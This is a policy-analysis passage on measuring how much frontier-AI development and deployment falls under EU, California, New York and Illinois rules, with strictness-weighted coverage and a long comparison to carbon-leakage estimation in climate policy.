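Usage data usually identify the model, but the company that serves it may not be the one that trained it. CSIS finds that the EU's duties for general-purpose models apply to model providers, and that companies that fine-tune someone else's model have light transparency duties. It also finds that California's duties apply only to frontier developers. Latham & Watkins' *California Assumes Role as Lead US Regulator of AI* adds that California's SB 53 does not make developers liable for what others do with their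 models.

| Case | Who has duties under the EU's rules | Who has duties under California's SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| A hosting company runs another company's open-weight model | The original provider | The original developer, if it has trained a model above 10^26 FLOP |
| A third party fine-tunes a model | The original provider, and to a lesser extent the fine-tuner | The original developer, on the same condition |
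| A company builds a product on a covered model | The model's provider | The model's developer |
| A foreign company offers a model | The foreign company, if it places the model on the EU market | The foreign company, if it has trained a model above 10^26 FLOP, although enforcement may be difficult |

#### Open-weight models on other companies' servers

A law like the EU's would require company C to assess C1's risks. But after the release, a hosting company could run C1 without company C's safety filters, and company C could not withdraw the copies. The European AI Office can restrict a model's access to the market, but this would not delete copies people had already downloaded.

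Publishing two figures would therefore be useful. With all four released models on sale in Europe, 100% of use in the example would run on a model covered by the European-style law, but only 75% would run on a model its developer could still correct or withdraw.

#### Fine-tuned models

Fine-tuning can remove safeguards, so the original developer's risk assessment may no longer describe the model that people use. California's SB 1047, which Governor Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have applied to fine-tuned models of at least 10^25 FLOP that cost at least $10 million, according to CSIS. SB 53 has no such category, so a small firm that fine-tunes another company's model usually has no duties under it.

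Fine-tuned models also complicate the data because they often have new names. An analyst who did not recognize a fine-tuned copy of A1 would record its use as uncovered. If the analyst did recognize it, counting its use as fully covered would overstate coverage unless company A had assessed what fine-tuning could do. A separate category for modified models would avoid both mistakes.

#### Products built on a covered model

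If a law firm's research tool sends its questions to A1, a covered model answers them, so they should count as covered use. But the tool's maker has no duties under SB 53, and the tool may be able to do things A1 cannot do alone. *Beyond Training* describes how a fairly weak model can become a powerful agent once a developer gives it tools and lasting memory.

A stricter measure would count only use in which the company that deals with the customer has its own duties. If two-thirds of A1's use came through other companies' products, this measure would lower the rule's coverage from 35% to 15%. The broader measure is the better default because frontier laws mainly concern the dangers of the underlying model, but the stricter one is useful when the risk comes from how a product uses the model.

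#### Services from abroad

Where a model runs is a poor guide to which law applies. When an American company hosts a Chinese open-weight model for a customer in Germany, the original Chinese provider still has the main duties under EU law, as long as it placed the model on the EU market.

It is also unclear how to count users outside the territory. If company C assesses C1 because it sells the model in Europe, and users in Brazil get the same model, it seems reasonable to count their use as well. But if company C released a separate version in Brazil without the European safeguards, users there would not benefit. A worldwide figure should therefore count foreign use only where the version is the same as the European one.

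### Capability from computation at the time of use

Even when usage data identify the model correctly, its training compute may be a poor guide to what it can do, because a user can get better results by spending more computation on each task. In *repeated sampling*, for example, a model produces many answers and a checking program selects one that works. If each attempt succeeds with probability *p* and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in *n* attempts is

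$$1 - (1 - p)^n$$

If its attempts were independent, a model that solves a problem 2% of the time would have an 18% chance of solving it within 10 attempts and an 87% chance within 100. Real attempts tend to repeat the same mistakes, so the gain is usually smaller. The gain also depends on recognizing a correct answer, which is easy for a program that must pass a test but hard for a business plan. Developers can also let a model reason for longer before it answers, or combine the answers of several models.

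None of this adds to the training compute that the law counts. *Beyond Training* suggests that a capability that takes 10^26 FLOP of training when the model answers in a single pass might need only 10^24 if the model does more computation when it is used. These figures are illustrative, but a model trained with 10^24 FLOP would be below both the European and Californian thresholds.

The law covers some of this capability, because a company that has to assess a model above the threshold can test it with many attempts and long reasoning, and a good assessment would do so. Coverage is weakest for smaller models that nobody has to assess. It also falls short after release, when users find ways to get more out of a model than its developer's tests did.

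A similar threshold for inference would not easily solve the problem. A model with 20 billion active parameters performs about 4 × 10^10 operations for each token, so an average agent request on OpenRouter, at 86,200 tokens, would take about 3 × 10^15 operations if the model processed every token afresh. Roughly three billion such requests would reach the EU's training threshold of 10^25, but OpenRouter's total traffic would reach it in a week, whatever customers asked for. A threshold on a service's total would mainly identify popular models, while a threshold on single requests would have to be billions of times lower than the one for training. It would be more sensible to monitor each customer's total over a period.

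### Oversight of models in use

*Beyond Training* rates 20 proposals for overseeing inference and finds that companies already sell the technology behind 15 of them. It also assesses how well each would hold up against 12 kinds of adversary, one for each combination of four roles (developer, hosting company, user and fine-tuner) and three levels of capability. The table shows eight of the proposals. It leaves out cases where a proposal doesn't apply, so the last three columns do not always add up to 12.

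| Proposal | Technology available | Adequate | Partial | Inadequate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Count the tokens in each request | Now | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| Identify customers and keep records of requests | Now | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Limit how much each customer can use | Now | 2 | 4 | 0 |
| Filter or block outputs | Now | 2 | 5 | 5 |
| Shut off a running service | Now | 2 | 5 | 2 |
| Have secure hardware certify what it ran | In 2–3 years | 2 | 6 | 1 |
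| Prove mathematically which model produced an output | In 5–10 years | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| Measure the energy of each request | Speculative | 0 | 0 | 6 |

"Now" means that the technology exists in commercial products, not that a regulator could rely on it. One author assigned the ratings, largely from companies' documentation. A second person independently rated seven of the proposals and gave five of them the same rating.

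Most of the ready-made measures work only if the hosting company is honest. For example, a hosting company already counts tokens to bill customers, but it could report false figures to a regulator. Secure hardware would make this harder. The model would run in a sealed part of the processor, which would sign a statement of what code it had run, and an outsider could check the signature. Google and Nvidia sell hardware with this feature, but the major AI companies do not offer it through their ordinary model interfaces. *Beyond Training* finds no proposal adequate against a hosting company with the resources of a state.

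Identifying customers and counting their tokens seems the best place to start. This would let a regulator notice a customer using an unusual amount of computation, and totals for each model would supply much of the data missing from estimates of deployment coverage. A determined customer could still spread the work over many accounts or providers.

Privacy is a stronger objection to monitoring use than to monitoring training, because requests can contain medical questions or trade secrets. OpenAI normally keeps logs for detecting abuse for 30 days and lets approved customers choose to have no data kept. Requiring companies to keep the content of every request would end that option. They could instead be required to report only the customer, the model and the number of tokens, which would reveal far less but would not be enough to distinguish a cyberattack from a large translation job.

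Such duties could also apply to companies that host open-weight models. S.B. 1047 would have set a precedent for duties on companies other than the developer by requiring operators of large computing clusters to check who their customers were. OpenRouter now has 131 hosting and other inference providers, up from 78 a year earlier. That is many more companies to supervise than there are frontier developers, but still few enough to identify. In the example, if commercial hosts served four-fifths of C1's use, adding them to the developer-based rule would raise deployment coverage from 75% to 95%. The remaining 5% would run on users' own machines, where no provider could keep records or shut off the service.

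## Weighting coverage by how strict the duties are

Coverage shares for training, research and use count a model as either covered or not, however much the law requires. Under the California Legislature's *SB-53 Artificial intelligence models* (2025), a smaller developer's transparency report for a frontier model must include the company's website, the release date, the supported languages and the intended uses, among other things, but it doesn't have to cover risk. That model counts as much as one in Europe, where officials can test a model and restrict its sale.

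The emissions-weighted carbon price solves the same problem for carbon, because a price is a measure of strictness. A tonne priced at $20 costs its emitter twice as much as one priced at $10, whichever government set the price. The duties in AI laws have no common unit. A safety framework is a document, an incident report has a deadline in hours, an audit happens once a year, and a requirement for permission before release lets an official block it. No market sets the value of these duties relative to each other, so someone has to score them and decide, for example, how many hours off a reporting deadline would make up for a missing audit.

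### The formula and its sensitivity to the scores

*Strictness-weighted coverage* counts each item in proportion to a score for its duties:

$$\text{strictness-weighted coverage} = \frac{\sum_i s_i \times q_i}{\sum_i q_i}$$

Here *q* is the size of an item, such as a model's training compute, and *s* is its score, from 0 for no duties to 1 for the strictest duties on the scale. If every covered item scored 1, the result would equal the ordinary coverage share.

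In the five-model example, the rule on released models above 10^26 FLOP covers A1 and B1, which took 5.0 of the 12.0 units of final-run compute, or 42%. Now suppose company A has to meet the full set of duties, while company B has to meet only a few because its revenue is too low for the rest to apply. A scorer gives A1 0.6 and B1 0.2, though other scorers could reasonably choose different numbers. Weighted coverage is then (0.6 × 3.0 + 0.2 × 2.0) / 12.0, or 18%. The share of compute covered at a score of 0.5 or above is 25%, all of it from A1.

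| Score for A1 | Score for B1 | Weighted coverage | Share scored 0.5 or above |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.2 | 18% | 25% |
| 0.4 | 0.2 | 13% | 0% |
| 0.8 | 0.5 | 28% | 42% |
| 0.2 | 0.6 | 15% | 17% |

Every row uses the same law and models, but weighted coverage ranges from 13% to 28%. The share at 0.5 or above ranges from zero to the full unweighted figure.

A deeper problem than disagreement over individual scores is that a scorer may be confident that one law is stricter than another but not know whether it is twice or three times as strict. Squaring every score keeps the laws in the same order, so the squared scores fit the scorer's judgement equally well. But A1 would score 0.36 and B1 0.04, and weighted coverage would fall from 18% to about 10%.

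Squaring the scores can change which country ranks higher. If one country covers all its frontier compute at a score of 0.3 and another covers half at 0.5, their weighted coverage is 30% and 25%. With squared scores it is 9% and 12.5%, so the second country ranks higher. This can't happen with carbon prices, because dollars have a fixed scale.

### Where the scores come from

People who agree on what the laws require can still rank them differently, depending on how they weight each duty. A score might cover three duties: publishing a safety framework, having an outside audit, and letting officials test a model on request. Illinois will require the first two once its law is fully in force in 2028. The EU's AI Act requires only the third, since a published framework is part of the voluntary Code of Practice. With equal weights, Illinois scores 0.67 and the EU 0.33. A scorer who thinks official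 testing matters most might give it a weight of 0.6 and the others 0.2 each, in which case Illinois would score 0.4 and the EU 0.6.

Scorers also make mistakes about the law. KPMG's *State AI Safety Laws* (2026) has a useful table showing which provisions appear in the laws of California, New York and Illinois. It marks three as unique to Illinois: a fee for large developers, a disclosure statement they must file, and a $1,000 daily penalty for failing to file it. All three are also in the New York State Senate bill that KPMG used. An index that gave one point for each row would therefore score New York three points too low. KPMG also credits only Illinois with requiring monthly updates for whistleblowers who report internally, although California's law requires them too.

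Other comparisons contain similar errors. CSIS gives Illinois's usual deadline for incident reports as 15 days, but the Illinois General Assembly's text gives 72 hours. *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) puts the maximum EU fine for withholding information at 1% of turnover, but the official summary in the European Commission's *Article 101* puts this offence under the 3% limit. These are careful publications, and each error is easy to correct by checking the law. The errors would be much harder to notice in an index that combined dozens of such entries into one number.

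A law's score also depends on decisions made after it passes. An analysis for the California Assembly described SB 53 as taking a "very light-touch approach". Ziosi and colleagues point out that much depends on choices California still has to make, such as how detailed frameworks must be and how officials sort through incident reports. New York's law could become stricter without a new vote, because the state's Department of Financial Services can add reporting requirements. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) calls the department's rulemaking and enforcement authority broad.

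#### Existing indices

*Most AI governance doesn't govern* comes closest to an index of strictness, with scores from 0 to 3 on 29 kinds of risk. Averaging over risks rewards breadth. A law with the top score on four catastrophic risks and zero on the rest would average 0.41, while a law that did the minimum for all 29 would average 1. That order is wrong for measuring oversight of the frontier, though it may be right for someone interested in AI policy as a whole.

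Other scorecards grade companies. CSIS cites the Future of Life Institute's 2025 AI Safety Index, which found that only three of seven firms reported substantive testing for dangerous capabilities linked to large-scale risks. It also cites a tracker of the safety commitments companies made in Seoul in 2024, which gave Anthropic a B– and the other leading developers a C or worse. Because a company can do more or less than the law requires, these grades would be misleading as scores for laws. They could help show whether companies behave differently where the duties are stricter.

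CSIS's comparison covers nine frameworks, including the Seoul commitments and a proposal by Anthropic. Four measures appear in all nine: a safety framework, its publication, risk assessment and risk mitigation. An index that only counted measures would give a voluntary promise the same credit as a duty backed by fines, so any index of binding oversight has to remove the voluntary frameworks first.

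At a minimum, several people should score each law independently and publish how often they agree, as *Beyond Training* did on a small scale.

### Three ways to report strictness

A single index lets a government track from year to year whether stronger duties are offsetting a fall in coverage. Its main flaw is that several weak duties can score as much as a strong one. If publishing a framework, filing a registration form and reporting incidents each earned 0.2, together they would score the same as an outside audit worth 0.6, even though they don't make up for the lack of an independent check.

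Reporting the share above a minimum standard avoids this, provided that the standard names the duties a law must contain. It also avoids the problem with squared scores, since a scorer only has to decide whether a law meets the standard, not by how much. The weakness is that a small change in a law's score can cause a large change in the share. With a numerical cut-off of 0.5, lowering A1's score from 0.50 to 0.49 would cut the covered share from 25% to zero, while the weighted figure would fall by only a quarter of a percentage point. A legislature could also strengthen a law considerably without changing the share if the law still fell short on one duty.

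The third design is to publish the share of frontier development that each duty covers. It needs no weights, and anyone who doubts a figure can check it against the law. But it gives no single overall figure, and readers may pick whichever share suits their argument. Two duties with the same name can also differ greatly in substance.

#### The duties in four laws

The table applies the third design to the EU and the three American states. "Large" means large frontier developers, and the dates show when a duty begins.

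| Duty | EU | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assess and reduce the model's risks | Yes | Large, under their own frameworks | As in California, from 2027 | As in California, from 2028 |
| Publish a safety framework | Voluntary Code only | Large | Large, from 2027 | Large, from 2028 |
| Report serious incidents | Yes, in 2 to 15 days under the Code | In 15 days | In 72 hours, from 2027 | In 72 hours, from 2027 |
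| Send officials summaries of internal-use risks | No general duty | Large | Large, from 2027 | Large, from 2027 |
| Register or notify | Notify the Commission of the model | No | Large, from 2027 | Large, from 2027 |
| Have an outside audit or evaluation | Voluntary Code, with exceptions | No | No | Large, from 2028 |
| Protect whistleblowers | Yes, under a separate directive | Yes | Not in this law | Yes, from 2027 |
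| Let officials test the model on request | Yes | No | No | No |
| Get permission before release | No | No | No | No |

The four laws come closest to agreement in the first and third rows, and the last row is empty. New York and Illinois will require disclosure statements covering matters such as the company's owners, offices and contacts. These statements are not licences, because neither law requires officials to judge whether a model is safe before it is released.

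A "yes" for incident reporting can cover very different duties. *Comparison of California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act* (Gluck, 2026) notes that some differences remain even though New York brought its law closer to California's. The most visible is the reporting deadline, which is much stricter in New York. All three states, however, count the theft of a model's parameters as a critical safety incident only if it results in death or bodily injury or meets one of the other definitions. The EU's Code sets a five-day deadline for reporting a serious cybersecurity breach and has no such condition. If thieves copied a frontier model and nobody had yet been hurt, a company following the Code might have to report it within five days, while a company in New York might not have to report it at all.

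#### Separate shares in the five-model example

To apply these duties to the five-model example, suppose all four released models are recent enough to fall fully under a European-style law, and state-style laws cover every model above 10^26 FLOP. Company B's revenue is still too low for it to have a large developer's duties.

| Duty | Models | Share of final-run compute, December 2026 | Share from January 2028 |
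|---|---|---|---|
| Report serious incidents | All five | 100% | 100% |
| Assess risks | All five | 100% | 100% |
| Publish a safety framework | A1, A3 | 75% | 75% |
| Let officials test the model on request | A1, A2, B1, C1 | 50% | 50% |
| Have an outside audit | A1, A3 from 2028 | 0% | 75% |
| Get permission before release | None | 0% | 0% |

This is much more informative than 18%. It shows, for example, that outside audits are the main change still to come.

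For a single headline figure, a minimum standard built from named duties works best. For example, compute could count only if the developer must assess a model's risks and report incidents, and someone outside the company can check. In December 2026, 50% of the compute meets that standard. In 2028 the figure rises to 100% if an Illinois audit counts as a check and stays at 50% if it does not. The reason not to count it is that the audit does not test A3's safety. Readers can see and dispute that choice more easily than if a scorer had turned it into a decimal.

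### Proxies measured in money, people and cases

An alternative to scoring duties is to look for something that already has a unit.

#### Compliance cost

The cost of complying is the closest equivalent to a carbon price, since both are costs that a policy imposes on a company. A carbon price indicates how strongly a policy pushes companies to cut emissions, because they keep cutting until the next cut would cost more than the price. But spending twice as much on lawyers to write the same safety framework does not make a company's model any safer. Christoph makes a similar point about the EU, where enforcement could produce paperwork without useful safety information.

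It is also hard to separate a law's cost from what companies would have spent anyway. The California Legislature found that the major developers had already adopted frontier AI frameworks voluntarily before SB 53. Having to publish one may add little to their costs, even if the duty is valuable because they can no longer drop the framework. A framework also costs roughly the same whether a company trains one large model or five, so if cost per FLOP were the measure, the law would seem to weaken each time training runs grew.

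New York and Illinois will each divide the cost of running their programmes among the large developers, which will produce an official figure for each developer's share. This figure also needs care, because it can change while the duties stay the same. If five companies shared the cost equally and a sixth registered, each of the first five would pay a sixth less for the same duties.

#### Maximum penalties

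Penalties are easier to compare. The table shows the largest fine for a single violation as a share of annual revenue, for a company just above the states' $500 million revenue threshold and for a company with $50 billion in revenue. It also includes two abandoned proposals for comparison.

| Law or proposal | At $500 million | At $50 billion |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | At least 3% | 3% |
| California SB 53 | 0.2% | 0.002% |
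| New York and Illinois, repeat violation | 0.6% | 0.006% |
| New York before its 2026 amendments, repeat violation | 6% | 0.06% |
| California's vetoed SB 1047, first violation | 2.4–11% | 0.02–0.11% |

The figures for New York's original version come from Morrison Foerster, which reports that the amendments cut the maximum penalty for a repeat violation from $30 million to $3 million. SB 1047 capped penalties at 10% of the cost of computing for a first violation and 30% after that, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*. The table's range of $12 million to $56 million is 10% of the cost of a 10^26 FLOP training run at the prices Denain and Wu assumed.

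On this measure, the EU is far stricter than any state, and the gap widens with company size. Christoph calculates that 3% of turnover would be more than €9 billion for Alphabet, Google's parent company. California's maximum penalty for one violation is about a ten-thousandth of that. The states' fixed amounts matter most to companies near the revenue threshold, and those companies don't have the most frontier compute.

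Even so, the maximum penalty is a poor measure of strictness. The states' limits apply to each violation, so a company that broke its framework 50 times could owe California $50 million. How well a penalty deters also depends on how likely the company thinks it is to pay. A 3% fine with a one in a hundred chance of being imposed has an expected cost of 0.03% of revenue, while a 0.2% fine with a one in four chance has an expected cost of 0.05%. The table also omits the EU's power to have a model withdrawn, which could cost a company more than any fine.

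Most importantly, penalties measure how severely a government can punish a breach, not how much the law requires. If laws were weighted by their penalties, one that only required companies to report their address, with a fine of 3% of turnover for failing to do so, would get the same weight as the AI Act.

#### Staff and budgets

The European Commission's AI Office had more than 140 staff in mid-2026, including over 40 in its AI safety unit, according to Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*. That is a little over two safety staff for each of the roughly 18 models that CSIS lists above the EU's threshold. Christoph cites the think tank Pour Demain's recommendation that the staff supervising general-purpose models grow to at least 160 by 2030. If Kumar and Manning's median forecast of 165 models by the end of 2028 is right, even 160 staff would be only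 about one per model, although many older models would need little attention by then.

Money is a less reliable sign of strictness. Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office* compares the office's €46.5 million with the £100 million that Britain's AI Security Institute started with, more than twice as much. But the British institute tests and studies models and does not enforce a law, so its budget adds nothing to binding coverage. In the United States, New York and Illinois raise funds by charging the companies, while California's SB 53 appropriated no money, so the state's agencies have to find it elsewhere in the state budget.

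Staff numbers are still worth publishing next to the share of models subject to checks, because 40 people can examine 18 models more thoroughly than four can. But multiplying the share by the number of staff would bring back the problem of arbitrary weights.

#### Enforcement actions

A low count of fines or investigations can mean either that companies comply or that nobody is checking, so even this seemingly direct evidence of a law's force is ambiguous. The EU's Digital Services Act is a useful precedent. Its duties for the largest online platforms began in August 2023, and the Commission soon opened proceedings against X and later against TikTok, AliExpress and Meta. Christoph notes that none of these early cases led to a fine in the first year, but that companies took the rules more seriously once they saw the Commission requesting information.

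The AI Office also does much of its work outside formal cases. The European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* describes "technical compliance dialogues" with companies as the office's first choice, with formal powers for cases where dialogue is not enough. If a company offers commitments during a later stage of dialogue, the Commission can make them legally binding, which would make the company's duties stricter without adding to the number of fines.

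The number of requests for information is no better as a measure. According to Christoph, the Commission has told companies that did not sign the Code of Practice to expect more requests. If another company refused to sign, the number might therefore rise even though the law had not changed.

Three U.S. states must publish reports on safety incidents, starting with California on 1 January 2027, New York in 2028 and Illinois in 2029. California's annual reports will also cover whistleblower reports. The figures will be anonymous and combined, so they can't be used to score individual models. They could show whether the duty to report leads to any reports, which is a better test of that duty than a scorer's rating.

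## How carbon leakage is defined and estimated

Stricter rules give companies more reason to move activity out of their reach, but neither a coverage share nor a strictness score shows how much has moved. In climate policy, *carbon leakage* is a rise in emissions outside the area of a policy that the policy itself causes. The IPCC (2007), the United Nations' climate science panel, defines the *leakage rate* as the rise in emissions outside divided by the reduction inside:

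$$\text{leakage rate} = \frac{\Delta E_{\text{outside}}}{-\Delta E_{\text{inside}}}$$

Here Δ*E* is emissions with the policy minus emissions without it. If a carbon price cuts emissions by 100 tonnes inside the area it covers and raises them by 14 tonnes outside, the leakage rate is 14% and global emissions fall by 86 tonnes. A rate above 100% means the policy raises global emissions. A negative rate means the policy also lowers emissions outside the area.

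Nobody can observe what emissions would have been without the policy, so researchers must estimate this *counterfactual*. Suppose a region's emissions fall from 500 to 420 million tonnes after it introduces a carbon price, while emissions elsewhere rise from 1,000 to 1,050 million. Dividing the rise of 50 by the fall of 80 gives a leakage rate of 63%. But if economic growth alone would have taken emissions to 520 million tonnes inside the region and 1,036 million outside, the policy cut emissions by 100 million tonnes inside and raised them by 14 million outside, so the true rate is 14%.

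A coverage share cannot replace this calculation. In the example, 28.6% of emissions carry a price after the policy starts, compared with 28.8% if there had been no leakage.

### How emissions move

*Carbon leakage in emissions trading systems* (Chen, Di Gregorio and Paavola, 2026) distinguishes several channels of leakage. The best known is competitiveness. A carbon price makes steel more expensive to produce, so a steelmaker may lose customers to foreign companies that do not pay it. The steelmaker may also keep its existing plant running but build the next one abroad, in which case the leakage appears only years later.

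Emissions can also leak without any production moving. If a large region burns less oil and gas, world prices fall and other countries burn more. A third channel works in the opposite direction, because a carbon price encourages companies to develop cleaner technology. When that technology spreads to countries without a carbon price, their emissions fall too.

Leakage can also happen within a country. Emissions trading systems often exempt small plants, and Chen and colleagues cite research in which these exemptions shift production towards smaller companies that pollute more. Higher electricity prices can also lead households and companies to burn fuel themselves.

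### Simulations made before a policy starts

Most estimates of the leakage rate come from economic models. A *general equilibrium model* represents a whole economy, with prices that adjust until supply matches demand in every market. Researchers run the model once with the policy and once without it, and use the run without it as the counterfactual. The accuracy of the estimate depends on the model's assumptions.

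*Would Border Carbon Adjustments prevent carbon leakage and heavy industry competitiveness losses?* (Branger and Quirion, 2013) combined 310 estimates from 25 studies, most of which used general equilibrium models, to estimate how much leakage a *border carbon adjustment* would prevent. This is a charge on imports for the carbon emitted in making them. Leakage estimates typically ranged from 5% to 25% without the adjustment, with a mean of 14%, and from −5% to 15% with it, with a mean of 6%.

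The means differ by eight percentage points, but the two groups of estimates also differ in other ways. Holding the other assumptions constant, Branger and Quirion found that a border adjustment lowers the leakage rate by six percentage points, so about six fewer tonnes would leak for every 100 tonnes cut where the policy applies. This is their most statistically robust result, and the adjustment reduced leakage in every pair of simulations that differed only in whether it was included.

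Estimated leakage is also higher in models where buyers switch easily between domestic and foreign versions of a product, and lower when more countries take part. Branger and Quirion's statistical model explained only about half of the variation between estimates. They also note that modellers compare their results with published ones and can adjust their settings in response. Agreement between the studies is therefore weaker evidence than 25 independent measurements would be.

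Chen and colleagues found a higher mean leakage rate of 27% in a newer set of 25 modelling studies, with results from −8% to 90%. They warn against applying the mean to any particular scheme. The mean is probably higher partly because many of these studies model only energy or a few carbon-intensive industries. General equilibrium models gave rates about 17 percentage points lower than other models.

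The leakage rate can depend on which sectors are counted, even if everyone agrees on the facts. Suppose a policy cuts 80 tonnes of emissions from power stations, with no leakage, and 20 tonnes from steelmaking, half of which leaks. The leakage rate is 50% for steel but 10% for the whole economy.

Estimated leakage falls sharply as more countries take part. In Chen and colleagues' analysis, covering another 10% of global emissions lowers the leakage rate by 4.7 percentage points. They also cite a simulation in which leakage through competitiveness falls from 28% to 3% if China joins the EU in cutting emissions. Wider participation leaves fewer places for production to move to, and China is a large producer of carbon-intensive goods.

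### Studies of existing schemes

Researchers who study a policy after it starts can use real trade and emissions data, but they have to separate the policy's effect from everything else that changed. Naegele and Zaklan (2019), in *Does the EU ETS Cause Carbon Leakage in European Manufacturing?*, combined trade data with official records from the EU's emissions trading system to look for leakage in *embodied carbon*, the emissions from making traded goods. If the system caused leakage, higher emission costs should go with higher imports or lower exports of embodied carbon. They tested four measures of the policy's strictness, using both net trade and trade between pairs of countries, and found no evidence of leakage.

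Another approach is to follow individual companies. In *Searching for Carbon Leaks in Multinational Companies*, Dechezleprêtre, Gennaioli and colleagues used data on where multinationals produced their emissions between 2007 and 2014. If a company moved production to avoid the EU's carbon price, its emissions should fall in Europe and rise elsewhere. Chen and colleagues report that the study found no significant evidence of this shift.

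The result is different for electricity in the north-eastern United States. The Regional Greenhouse Gas Initiative (RGGI) caps emissions from power stations in several states, but the grid connects those states to others without a cap. Fell and Maniloff (2018), in *Leakage in regional environmental policy*, used detailed data on generation and transmission and found that RGGI reduced coal power in the participating states and increased gas power in the surrounding area.

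Total emissions can fall even when leakage occurs. Suppose a coal plant inside the scheme emits one tonne per megawatt-hour and a gas plant outside emits 0.4 tonnes. If the coal plant produces 100 megawatt-hours less and the gas plant replaces all of it, emissions fall by 100 tonnes inside the scheme and rise by 40 tonnes outside. All of the lost generation has moved, but the leakage rate for emissions is 40%, and total emissions fall by 60 tonnes. If a coal plant outside the scheme with the same emissions rate had replaced the power, the leakage rate would have been 100%.

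Chen and colleagues pooled the results of studies like these, after excluding those with a medium or high risk of bias. The effects in the table are changes in outcomes such as imports, power generation or the number of foreign subsidiaries. They are not leakage rates, and their sizes cannot be compared between rows.

| Where researchers looked | Studies pooled | Average effect | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
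| International trade | 3 | 0.03 | −0.03 to 0.09 |
| Electricity trade between US states | 4 | 0.22 | −0.03 to 0.46 |
| Transfers of emissions within a company | 4 | 0.04 | −0.02 to 0.10 |
| Investment | 4 | 1.07 | 0.54 to 1.59 |

Only the investment result is clearly different from zero. The underlying studies find that companies covered by a trading system, including German and Italian companies in the EU's, invest more in places without one. The effect is stronger in industries that trade a lot or can move easily. For electricity, the average combines a small but statistically significant rise in coal power outside the trading systems with a larger, very uncertain rise in other generation.

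The average carbon price in China's regional pilot schemes was only about $5 a tonne, yet within three years researchers found that companies were directing investment to regions and countries without a scheme. Regulated companies also shifted emissions to unregulated sister companies. In Japan, by contrast, companies in the Tokyo and Saitama schemes cut emissions at their unregulated sites too. Leakage therefore depends on more than the carbon price and whether nearby places have one.

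### Reshuffling

A regulated market can appear to become cleaner without any change in production. In *reshuffling*, also called resource shuffling, sellers send their existing clean output to the regulated market and the rest elsewhere. Electricity is especially easy to reshuffle. Power from different plants mixes on the grid, so a contract usually determines which plant a buyer has paid for.

California's trading system covers emissions from imported electricity as well as from power stations in the state. Suppose a company in a neighbouring state has a coal plant and a hydroelectric plant, each producing 100 megawatt-hours. It used to sell the coal power to California and the hydropower at home. To avoid the carbon cost, it swaps the two contracts. California records a cut of 100 tonnes, although both plants run as before.

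Whether this counts as leakage depends on how the analyst assigns emissions. If the analyst assigns them to the state that uses the electricity, California's fall by 100 tonnes and the neighbour's rise by 100, so the leakage rate is 100%. If the analyst assigns them to the state where the plant stands, neither state's emissions change, so there is no cut and no leakage. Both methods correctly show no change in the total, but an analyst who looked only at California's imports would report a 100-tonne cut.

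The amount of existing clean output limits reshuffling. If neighbouring states have 300 megawatt-hours of hydropower that they do not already sell to California, and California imports 100 megawatt-hours, all of its imports can be clean on paper. If it imports 400, at least 100 must come from other sources. Reshuffling is therefore easiest when the regulated market is small compared with the clean supply around it.

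Chen and colleagues cite a simulation by Caron and colleagues in which a version of California's programme without restrictions on imported electricity had 45% leakage. This helps explain why the state covers imports. California also bans reshuffling, but it is hard to prove that a seller would have supplied different power without the carbon price.

The EU has tried another solution for electricity in its Carbon Border Adjustment Mechanism (CBAM), a border charge on certain imports. According to the European Commission's *Application of the Regulation on the Carbon Border Adjustment Mechanism* (2025), importers must normally use a default emissions figure based on fossil-fuel generation. They can claim a lower figure only if they meet strict conditions, such as those on their contracts with the power producer and on congestion between the two grids.

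A default value leaves little to gain from swapping contracts, but also little reward for making a foreign grid cleaner. Many companies and other interested parties told the European Commission that the conditions for using real figures were too hard to meet, and at the end of 2025 it was considering relaxing them. Relaxing them would reward building new wind farms, but would probably also make it easier to relabel old hydropower.

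### What the studies can miss

The lack of leakage in European trade data may partly reflect how well the EU protected its industry. Most of the trade studies cover years when factories received generous free allowances. The IPCC noted in 2007 that governments tend to exempt or protect the sectors most likely to move. Naegele and Zaklan's result is therefore good evidence about the trading system as it operated, but we can't infer much from it about what would happen if companies had to pay for all their emissions.

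Leakage through investment takes longer to study because a steelmaker with a working blast furnace may keep using it for years, even after deciding never to build another in Europe. Many simulations leave out this kind of leakage because they assume capital cannot move between countries. Studies of real investment do detect it, but they measure the number of subsidiaries or the value of investments. A new sales office and a new cement works can each count as one subsidiary, so these studies don't measure how many tonnes of emissions leaked.

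Trade data can be too coarse to detect small shifts. For example, the chemical industry exports many pharmaceuticals, which take little energy to make and compete on more than price, so the sector's total could hide a fall in exports of an energy-intensive chemical. Recessions and changes in demand also affect trade far more than a modest carbon price does. Electricity studies have a similar problem. One study that Chen and colleagues cite attributes more of the switch to gas in the RGGI area to falling gas prices than to the scheme.

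Leakage through fuel prices is even harder to observe. Researchers usually compare companies or regions that pay a carbon price with similar ones that do not. But cheaper oil affects all unregulated countries at once, so none of them can serve as an unaffected comparison. Chen and colleagues note that one simulation of a switch from coal to gas gives a leakage rate of 42%, but that extra American coal exports and gas production could push the total above 100%.

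Comparisons between regions can also exaggerate leakage. If a company moves one plant from a regulated region to the region used for comparison, the gap between them grows by two plants, because one region loses a plant and the other gains it.

Because leakage is hard to measure, governments often rely on indicators of leakage risk when they decide which industries to protect. Resources for the Future's *Leakage in Climate Policy Discourse* describes the usual combination of trade intensity (imports plus exports, divided by turnover) and emissions per tonne of product. An industry can score highly on both and still not move, for instance because its product is expensive to transport. These indicators are reasonable for choosing where to look for leakage, but they do not show that any has occurred.

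### The EU's border charge

The EU's Carbon Border Adjustment Mechanism (CBAM) should eventually provide much better evidence on leakage, because it will replace the free allowances that may have hidden it. CBAM covers iron and steel, cement, aluminium, fertilisers, hydrogen and electricity. Importers had to start reporting the emissions from making these goods in October 2023, and they owe a charge on goods imported since January 2026. The EU will not start selling the certificates that importers need until February 2027, and the charge will reach its full level only in 2034, when the last free allowances for these goods end, although *A guide to the EU CBAM* (Neder, 2026) describes the mechanism as fully in force.

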